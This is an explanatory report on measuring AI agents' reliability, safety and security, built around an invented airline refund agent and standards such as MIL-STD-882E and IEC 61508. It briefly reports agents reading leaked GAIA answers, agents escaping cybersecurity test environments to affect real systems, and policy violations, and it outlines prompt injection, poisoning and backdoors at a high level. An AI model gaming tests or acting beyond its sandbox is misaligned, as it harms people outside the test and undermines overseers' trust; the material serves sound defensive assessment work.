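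*Consistency* is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, the metric uses p̂, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task with 90% success scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one with 50% success scores 0. A task with 10% success also scores 0.64, because consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. Over five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because runs rarely split evenly between success and failure, and an odd number of runs never can.

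According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the preprint used a faulty version of this formula. That version gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so the preprint's consistency scores are not comparable with the current ones.

Two further metrics compare the agent's actions between runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Another compares the resources used, such as time and money. It divides the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, averages the results and takes e to the power of minus that average. If the standard deviation is half the mean for every resource, the score is about 0.61.

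*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. It has separate scores for technical faults, for changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and for rewording the request. If rewording lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the agent scores 0.9.

*Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. *Calibration* compares confidence with actual success rates. Testers sort an agent's *N* answers into groups by confidence, and for each group *b*, with n_b answers, they compare the average confidence with the share that were correct:

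calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

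predictability = 1 − (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose two versions of the refund agent each decide 90 of 100 requests correctly. The first always reports 90% confidence, so its calibration is perfect, but staff cannot tell which ten decisions to check. Its predictability is 0.91. The second reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, so staff could catch all ten errors by reviewing only the low-confidence decisions. Its calibration is lower, at about 0.93, but its predictability is higher, at 0.99.

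This predictability score also rises with accuracy. An agent that reported its true overall success rate as its confidence on every task would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some of the improvement in newer models' predictability may therefore come from their higher accuracy.

### The Princeton study's results

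Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions they used require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including airline refunds and cancellations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

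Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero where the models allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, made tool calls fail with 20% probability, and changed the formats of data and tools. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Overall reliability improved slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Most handled technical faults and changed formats well, but some became less accurate when the same request was reworded.

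Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence scores were almost useless for picking out errors. Only those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modestly useful. Such scores would do little to protect an airline that let its agent decide which refunds needed human review.

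Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, although they generally did better on calibration and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The metric may also explain part of the pattern. On Princeton's dashboard, the least accurate agent succeeds in 16.7% of attempts but has an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it fails consistently. Another agent, with 66.5% accuracy, scores 0.69.

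The scale also affects how small the gains in overall reliability look. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Because the lowest reliability score is already 0.69, reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy. The finding that the two have improved at different rates is more convincing for particular metrics, such as discrimination on GAIA, than for the overall score.

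In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed 15 agents, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The final results include fixes for several leaks in the GAIA tests. Agents had been able to open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases had gone straight to websites that published them.

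Rabanser and colleagues note that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested agents on each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The study used only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a success rate of 70% has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, however many times the agents repeat the tasks.

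Models are not yet capable enough to make separate reliability tests unnecessary. One objection to such tests is that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it, and that developers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail in very different ways. In the auditing results, for example, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ greatly in repeatability at almost equal accuracy. *APIFlow-Bench* gives the objection some support, since the strongest models there lost very little when every run had to succeed, but Claude Opus 5 lost 19 points on the business tasks.

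Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable, since someone using a model for brainstorming wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight the metrics that do not suit their purpose. How much reliability users need also depends on how much the agent does without human review.

### Failures in use

Once a system is running, its operators can count actual failures. To turn the count into a rate, they must also record *exposure*, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Pan and colleagues show why exposure is needed, using records of driverless-car tests on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The events counted are disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, most of which are not crashes.

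| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove much further. Even this rate is an imperfect measure of danger, since it leaves out hazardous driving when the car stayed in autonomous mode. For an AI agent, exposure could be measured in requests, hours of work or tool calls. Public collections of AI incidents rarely include a measure of exposure, so they can show what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

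Failures also tend to come in clusters. The variance of Waymo's monthly failure counts around their trend was about twice what it would be if failures were independent and their rate changed steadily. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change, although the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. The refund agent's failures would probably cluster too, since one wrong entry in the fare table could produce 50 bad refunds in a day. An analyst who treated them as 50 separate problems would misjudge both the agent and the value of correcting the entry.

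Pan and colleagues recommend a formal system for reporting each failure, finding its cause and recording the correction. Engineers can treat a retrained model or a stricter permission as a repair and compare the failure rates before and after it. If the rate falls as repairs accumulate, engineers call this reliability growth.

Reliability can also decline without anyone changing the model. *Drift* is a gradual change in the inputs, data or surroundings that makes earlier evidence less relevant. For example, passengers may start sending photographs of receipts, or another airline may change the format of its booking records. Operators can watch for unusual inputs, staff overruling the agent more often, and errors on a fixed set of test requests. If the agent starts failing the test requests, something in the system has probably changed. If it still passes them but fails more often in live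 use, a change in the live requests is the more likely cause. A more sensitive alarm detects drift sooner but produces more false alarms, so its setting should depend on how much harm late detection and false alarms would each cause.

*Correlated failures* are failures that tend to happen together. Suppose three agents each make a wrong decision on 10% of requests and the airline follows the majority. The majority would be wrong on 2.8% of requests if the agents' errors were independent, but on 10% if the agents were copies of one model and always made the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' separate reliabilities. They also note that most research on agents' reliability uses simulated tasks or deliberately inserted faults, so it cannot show how often such failures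 occur in real use.

### How much a clean record proves

A long test without failures does not show that an agent's failure rate is zero. Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual standard error estimate is zero when there are no failures, which could wrongly suggest that there is no uncertainty.

A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

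(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the airline would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in those 30,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the airline would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to reach its target.

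These trials must be independent and must resemble real use. Running 300 test requests 100 times each produces 30,000 results but shows little about how the system handles other requests. Changing the system can also make earlier trials irrelevant. If the airline handles 1,000 requests a day, it needs a month without a failure to support the claim. A vendor that updates the model every three weeks would interrupt the count before the month was over.

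This method is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates. US aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and supporting that figure through failure-free operation alone would take about three billion hours. Engineers can find rare failures sooner through *accelerated testing*, in which they deliberately create difficult conditions. For the refund agent, these could include damaged booking records, contradictory messages and a payment tool that stops responding halfway through a transaction. Such tests show how the agent fails and whether its safeguards work. The airline can use them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use only if it also knows how often those conditions occur.

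## Assessing safety

Even 30,000 requests without a failure would not show that the refund agent is safe, because following the airline's own rules can cause harm. Similarly, a table saw with no guard may start every morning for twenty years and cut whatever touches the blade, including fingers, so it is reliable but dangerous. A reliability test would rank it above a saw with an oversensitive cut-off that stops the blade several times a day on damp wood, even though each of these failures delays the carpenter by only a minute and injures nobody.

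Safety assessors therefore start from possible harms and work back to the conditions that could produce them. Engineers call this search a *hazard analysis*.

### A hazard analysis of the refund agent

One established procedure is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists a first change to it from September 2023. Khlaaf recommends the standard as a basis for AI assessments because it covers whole systems, including their software. Assessors list the hazards, give each one a severity category from 1 to 4 and a probability level from A to E, and read the risk level from a matrix:

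| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, F, is for hazards that the designers have eliminated.

The military severity categories fit an airline's refund desk badly. A catastrophic event is one that could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. A purely financial loss below $100,000 is negligible, so almost every mistake the agent could make would be negligible. The standard permits tailored categories if they derive from its own and have formal approval. The airline could use the version that Khlaaf uses, which includes harms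 that language models can cause. An error is in category 2 if it has serious consequences for many people, category 3 if it has serious consequences for a few, and category 4 if it does no long-term harm.

The probability levels also need adapting. The standard describes them mostly in words, recommends measured rates where they exist, and generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million. That figure means little without a unit of exposure. If the airline handles 1,000 requests a day, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per request would happen about once every three years on average. Levels based on calendar time are easier to interpret. Suppose the airline calls a hazard frequent if it causes harm at least daily, probable if at least monthly, occasional if at least yearly, remote if at least once a century, and improbable if less often than that.

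The analysis might then look like this, with invented figures. The first two rows use the failure and harm rates from the earlier calculation.

| Hazard | First rating | Safeguard | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fare rule cancels the flight home when a passenger claims a refund for the outbound flight | 3B, serious: about 12 a month | The airline abolishes the rule | F, eliminated |
| The agent cancels the wrong booking | 3B, serious: about 6 a month | The booking software asks the passenger to confirm which flight to cancel, which stops 19 in 20 errors | 3C, medium: about 4 a year |
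| A wrong entry in the fare table leads to hundreds of cancellations in a day | 2C, serious: about once a year | The booking software blocks the agent after 20 cancellations in an hour | 3C, medium: about once a year, with far fewer passengers |
| The agent refuses a valid claim | 4A, medium: about 5 a day | Passengers can appeal to a clerk, who corrects 9 in 10 errors | 4B, medium: about one every two days |

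The airline can write each safeguard as a *safety requirement* that engineers can implement and test. The second row's requirement might read: "The booking software shall not cancel a flight unless the passenger has confirmed that flight by number and date." The third row's might read: "After 20 cancellations in an hour, the booking software shall refuse further cancellations from the agent until a clerk restarts it." Khlaaf recommends recalculating the ratings after each round of safeguards and continuing until no undesirable risk is left.

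The Department of Defense ranks eliminating a hazard as the most effective safeguard, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered protective features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Teams should avoid relying on the last group alone for critical or catastrophic hazards. Telling an agent in its prompt never to cancel a flight the passenger still needs is closest to a procedure, because the model may not follow the instruction. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted software account. Checks outside the agent, which it cannot switch off, should enforce those limits.

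The matrix is too coarse to show some improvements. The appeals process removes 90% of the harm from wrongful refusals, but the risk is still rated medium. The second ratings are forecasts until someone tests the safeguards. If passengers habitually click "confirm" without reading, the confirmation step may stop far fewer than 19 in 20 errors.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

A single rating also hides the range of outcomes one hazard can have. Most passengers who lose their flight home will pay for a new ticket and a night in a hotel. A few will miss an operation or a court date, and a very small number will run out of essential medicine. An assessor who rates the usual outcome will choose category 3, while one who rates the worst outcome will choose category 1.

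Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick offered a way round this choice in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They define risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The risk is the whole list of answers:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequence. Suppose that before any safeguards, 200 passengers a year lose a flight they need, and 1 in 10,000 of them has a life-threatening emergency as a result. The list would contain about 200 disrupted journeys a year and one such emergency every 50 years. On the airline's matrix these are 3B and 1D, which both count as serious, but they call for different safeguards. Quick rebooking would help with the first, and an emergency telephone line with the second.

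Assessors can also sort the scenarios by severity and add up the likelihoods, starting from the worst. This gives a curve showing how likely the system is to cause harm of at least a given severity. Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing the scenarios to probability multiplied by consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent minor harm can have the same product.

### Integrity levels

Once a hazard analysis has produced a safeguard, engineers need to decide how dependable it must be. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. *Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives their numerical targets:

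| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure when needed | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column applies to safeguards that have to act no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts a pipeline when the normal controls fail. The other column applies to safeguards that act more often or all the time. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. A safeguard that has to act once a year and fails 1 time in 100 will let through about one hazardous event a century. One that runs continuously and fails dangerously once in a million hours will have a dangerous failure about once in 114 years.

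Using the wrong column can make a weak safeguard look adequate. The airline's confirmation step misses 1 in 20 wrong cancellations, a failure probability of 0.05, which seems to meet SIL 1 in the low-demand column. But the step acts about 73 times a year, so the high-demand column applies, and there SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years. If each missed cancellation counts as a dangerous failure, the step has nearly four a year, about 40 times the limit.

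To earn a SIL, a safeguard must meet qualitative requirements as well as a numerical target. *Concepts and Requirements* explains that the numbers mainly concern hardware, while the qualitative requirements address *systematic failures*. These failures have a definite cause, such as a design error, which only a change to the design, procedures or documentation can remove. Higher levels require closer examination of how engineers designed, produced and tested the safeguard.

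The current edition of IEC 61508 was published in 2010, before modern language models. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), treats AI as a class of software technology and clarifies how it fits within the standard's scope, but largely refers readers to outside guidance for detail.

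ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) already provides some of that guidance. It covers three arrangements: AI can be part of a safety function, conventional software can protect people from equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function. The airline's confirmation step is an example of the second, which is the easiest to assess because the safeguard contains no machine learning.

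TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but doesn't set requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to set them. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as setting requirements for the same three arrangements, to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series will cover how security threats can affect safety. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the third part, which contains examples.

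### Failure modes and whole systems

Assessors disagree about how best to find hazards in AI systems. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Khlaaf argues that FMEA and similar hardware techniques are unsuitable for measuring the safety of AI. These techniques were designed around random faults in physical components, such as radiation damage to a circuit. Engineers know what each of these components should do, how often it breaks and how long it takes to repair.

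Software does not wear out in this way. If two parts of a program change the same stored value at the wrong moment, the cause is a design mistake that replacing the computer will not fix. Looking for random failures will not reveal such mistakes, and analysing parts one at a time misses harms caused by their interactions. Khlaaf thinks these problems are worse for machine-learning models because their behaviour is less predictable. She thinks FMEA can still find defects in components, but only as part of a wider analysis of the system.

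Khlaaf points to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as one method for the wider analysis. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, then ask when each control action would be hazardous. An action can be hazardous if someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. For the refund agent, one control action is "cancel this booking". An analyst who asks when that action would be hazardous will think of the passenger who still intends to fly home, and so finds the problem even though the model, the fare table and the booking software are all working as specified.

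Pan and colleagues argue for their adapted form of FMEA, which covers the agent's components as well as how it behaves and its links with people and other systems. The entry for unsafe actions, for example, lists causes such as excessive permissions, ambiguous instructions and mistaken targets. The warning signs include attempts to make destructive tool calls, and the controls include confirmation, an independent check on each action and the ability to undo it.

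The adapted method addresses much of Khlaaf's criticism because it does not assume random faults or need a known failure rate for each part. It also helps the airline's engineers with monitoring, which a list of hazards alone would not. But the analyst still starts by listing what could go wrong with the system's behaviour. The fare rule causes harm even when the system behaves correctly, so an analyst could complete every row and miss it. The airline would do better to find its hazards with a system-level method and then use the adapted FMEA to work out how each one could arise and how staff would notice it.

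### Estimating likelihoods without a failure history

Neither method estimates how likely a harm is. Nuclear engineers do this with *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and combines the failure rates of the equipment involved. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the technique does not transfer directly to general-purpose models. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its behaviour can change with each update.

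Their version starts with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and its means of acting on the world, and ask what harm each could contribute to. They then trace the steps from the system to harm in society. For each scenario, they use scales with reference examples to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, typically an order of magnitude wide, instead of giving a precise probability. They record their evidence and assumptions, reconcile the estimates with results from benchmarks and other tests, and combine everything in a report card.

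Dividing a scenario into steps shows where the uncertainty lies. In the earlier example, a fraudster wants a general-purpose model to write fake emails from an airline. Assessors might consider three steps: the model complies, an email gets past a passenger's spam filter, and the passenger enters a card number. If they can only place the probability of each step between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If tests then show that the model complies 5% of the time, the range narrows to between 5 in a million and 5 in 10,000. The range is still wide, but the assessors now know that more tests of the model would hardly help and that they need data on spam filters and passengers.

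The probability bands show uncertainty but do not supply the missing evidence. When a step has no precedent, assessors choose its band by judgement, and the true probability may lie outside that band. Two teams could reasonably reach different results. The written assumptions are then the most useful part of the assessment, because they let a reader find the step on which the teams disagree.

### A safety score for agents

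For agents that already exist, testers can count harmful actions directly. Rabanser and colleagues did this in their reliability study, using a narrow definition of safety: how serious the consequences are when an agent breaks a rule during an ordinary task. Testers first write a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data. A language model then reads the record of each task and identifies violations, which count as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. The score is:

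safety = 1 − P(violation) × (average severity of tasks with a violation)

On τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, the constraints covered unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, identity checks and customers' attempts to get round company policy. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or medium severity and high-severity ones were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a few serious violations, such as exposing personal data, could rule out using an agent where the stakes are high.

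The score can hide exactly those cases. Suppose one agent commits a medium-severity violation on 2% of tasks, and another commits a high-severity violation on 1%:

First agent: 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99

Second agent: 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99

Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent would commit 200 medium violations and no severe ones, while the second would commit 100 severe ones. That difference would matter greatly to an airline. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average. They trace its formula to Kaplan and Garrick, whose full list of scenarios would have distinguished the two agents. Reporting the violation rate separately for each severity level, as the study also does for τ-bench, avoids the problem.

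The equal scores also depend on the severity weights. In this scheme a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas the financial thresholds in the military standard rise tenfold from one category to the next. If the weights also rose tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 to 1, the first agent would score 0.998 and the second would still score 0.99.

Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little damage and a few are catastrophic. Small tests are likely to miss those few. Each agent's τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, each run five times. Even if none of those 130 runs contained a severe violation, the true rate could be more than 2%. The language model that judges the violations can also make mistakes, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It checks only for violations of the listed constraints, so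 an agent that strands passengers by following the fare rule could get the maximum score of 1.

### Tests that affect real systems

Tests of AI agents can cause harm if the agents can reach the outside world. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents affected real systems by breaking out of their test environments or using connections that were still open. Safeguards were weaker than usual or switched off at the time. Pan and colleagues count such incidents as reliability failures because the agents were operating outside the conditions specified for the test.

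Suppose the airline tests its refund agent on invented bookings but leaves a connection to the live booking system open. One invented booking number matches a real one, and the agent cancels a real passenger's booking. A clerk notices and restores it within the hour. The severity of that outcome is negligible, but a hazard analysis would also consider what could have happened if nobody had noticed before the passenger reached the airport, or if the agent had cancelled hundreds of real bookings.

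Such harm affects people outside the test, so a score for how well the agent completes its tasks could miss it entirely. Pan and colleagues include this type of failure in their adapted FMEA. The causes they list are weakened safeguards, unintended routes out of the test environment and overlap between test targets and real ones. Their controls include checking every target, allowing connections only to approved addresses and isolating the system automatically when it crosses a boundary.

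Cutting the test environment off from all live systems eliminates the hazard instead of just reducing it, but makes the tests less like real use. The airline can't do the same once the agent is at work, because the agent needs the live booking system to do its job. Safety then depends more on limiting what the agent can do and on noticing quickly when it acts outside those limits. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring how long operators take to detect and contain an unsafe action, and what share of unsafe actions the controls stop before those actions have any outside effect.

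## Assessing security

The airline can rate accidents by how often they would happen in ordinary use, but it can't rate attacks that way, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes a system fail and then uses it repeatedly. Suppose a particular receipt layout makes the refund agent pay $500 that it should refuse, and 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests has that layout. At 1,000 requests a day, the airline would lose $500 about every 100 days, or $5 a day. A fraudster who discovered the layout and submitted 50 such claims a day would take $25,000 a day. The agent's average score on ordinary requests would barely reflect the flaw.

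### Threat models and attack surfaces

Security assessors start with a *threat model*, a description of who might attack the system, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Lin and colleagues name three elements of any AI security problem: an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability, a weakness the adversary can exploit. The refund agent's assets include the payment tool, the booking records and passengers' personal data. Its adversaries might include a fraudster with an ordinary booking, a dishonest clerk, or someone who tampers with the model before the vendor delivers it.

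Assessors then ask which of three properties each adversary could damage. *Confidentiality* means only authorised people can obtain the system's data or the model. *Integrity* means nobody can improperly change the system's data or decisions. *Availability* means the system works when its users need it. A fraudster who obtains an undeserved refund violates integrity, and an attacker who floods the agent with messages until passengers can't use it violates availability.

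The *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker could put something into the system or get something out. Chang and colleagues show that it becomes much larger when a model works as an agent, because external tools, stored memory and messages from other agents give attackers more routes. They also count suppliers and human operators as part of the attack surface. An assistant that only answered questions about fare rules would have a much smaller attack surface than the refund agent, which also reads attachments and makes payments.

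A security finding holds only for the attackers in the threat model. If the airline's testers consider only outsiders who write to the agent as passengers, even a perfect result doesn't show that the agent is secure against an attacker who has taken over a clerk's laptop.

### The main classes of attack

NIST publishes a widely used classification of attacks on machine learning systems. In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the main classes differ in what the attacker can influence and which property the attack violates. The airline examples below are invented.

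| Class | What the attacker influences | What the attack can violate | Example for the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data or the model itself, sometimes through a supplier | Integrity, availability or confidentiality | A model trained on tampered records approves one group's false claims |
| Evasion | An input to a finished model | Integrity | A receipt checker accepts an altered image |
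| Direct prompt injection | The user's own message | Integrity, availability or confidentiality; also limits on misuse | A message persuades the agent to ignore the fare rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Material that the model reads from elsewhere | Integrity, availability or confidentiality | An attached document contains instructions that the agent follows |
| Privacy attacks | Questions put to a finished model | Confidentiality | An outsider recovers training data or copies the model |

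Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where security engineers usually say "confidentiality", and they count model theft as a privacy attack. For generative AI they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the developer placed on the model.

Ordinary tests can miss some of these attacks. A *backdoor* is a weakness that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a particular pattern in the input. Without the pattern, the model can behave normally, so thousands of successful test requests would not reveal the backdoor.

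The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to conventional cybersecurity. The airline needs both kinds of assessment because a thief could copy the model by breaking into a server, without sending the model any questions.

### Attack success rate

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Its practical meaning depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula from reliability testing gives the chance that at least one succeeds. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance.

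Real attempts are rarely independent, and the average success rate does not show how they are related. Suppose two versions of the refund agent each resist 99% of attempts. In the first, every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. In the second, 1 of 100 known methods always works and the others never do. A fraudster who wants ten false refunds would need about 1,000 attempts against the first version. Against the second, the fraudster would need about 50 attempts to find the working method and nine more to get the remaining refunds, and could then sell the method to others. The airline could repair the second version more easily, but only if it found the flaw.

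A test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence of security than it seems. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. A *black-box* attacker has little or none, and may only be able to send inputs and see the answers. *Gray-box* attacks lie between the two. Black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders can do, while white-box tests show how the system would fare against the best-informed attacker. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour,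 testers should assume attackers have them.

Testers also need to know whether the attack is *adaptive*, meaning that it takes the system's defences into account. Suppose the airline installs a filter that blocks all 500 attacks in a published collection. A fraudster who knew about the filter would look for an attack that it missed, just as the attacker in Lin and colleagues' example computes a new checksum for an altered message. Real attacks could then succeed more often even though the filter still blocked every attack in the collection.

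Assessors usually can't prove that an AI system is secure. Cryptographers can prove that some methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them. Some theoretical results set limits on how effective common defences can be.

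An attack success rate means little unless readers also know what counted as success, which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, what they knew, whether they could adapt, and which safeguards were switched on. A system with a 2% success rate for a single attempt with a fixed set of attacks may be less secure than one with a 20% success rate for a skilled team with 100 attempts and full knowledge of the defences. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a team with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

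### Estimating how likely an attack is

The success rate is the probability that an attack works if someone attempts it, so assessors must separately estimate how often attempts will occur. For accidents, they can often estimate the corresponding frequency from past records, because hazards such as storms do not depend on what someone could gain by causing them. Fraud attempts might become more common if an airline raised its refund limit from $500 to $5,000, because a flaw that nobody had bothered to exploit could become worth an attacker's time. Defences also change where attacks occur. An airline that blocked forged receipts might see fewer of them and more attempts to impersonate staff, so last year's counts would overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

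Assessors can instead ask how much effort an attack takes, how exposed the system is and how bad the result would be. Exposure here means how easily attackers can reach the system, not how much it is used.

The effort an attack takes can sometimes be measured in money. Suppose an attempt to obtain a false $500 refund succeeds 1% of the time. It brings in $5 on average, so it is profitable only if it costs less than that. An attacker who can send free messages from a new account will make a profit. If the airline accepts claims only from passengers with a paid booking and locks the account after three refusals, each attempt could cost far more than $5. Attempts would still succeed 1% of the time, but they would no longer be worth making. If the refund limit were $5,000, the break-even cost would rise to $50, and some attackers might return.

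An assessor can use the three ratings to rank threats without estimating their probability. Fraud by passengers takes little effort, and the agent is open to everyone who books, but each payment is limited. Tampering with the vendor's model would take much more effort and fewer people could attempt it, but it could affect every decision. The airline has reason to guard against both, with different measures. However, the effort an attack requires is not a substitute for its likelihood, because a well-funded attacker will make a great effort for a large enough gain.

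### A rule-based security assessment

Ratings of this kind often depend on the judgement of the person making them. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, October 2026) proposed replacing much of that judgement with fixed rules. The framework uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and the mitigations for each.

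An assessor first inspects specified files, such as configuration files and security policies, and scores each security control from 0 to 3. For limits on how often someone can use the system, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to conditions. The full scheme has 62 controls.

A program then combines the controls into a strength for each mitigation. Some controls are mandatory, while others can stand in for one another:

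mitigation strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control)

If the mandatory controls score 2 and 3 and the alternatives score 0 and 1, the mitigation's strength is min(2, 1) = 1.

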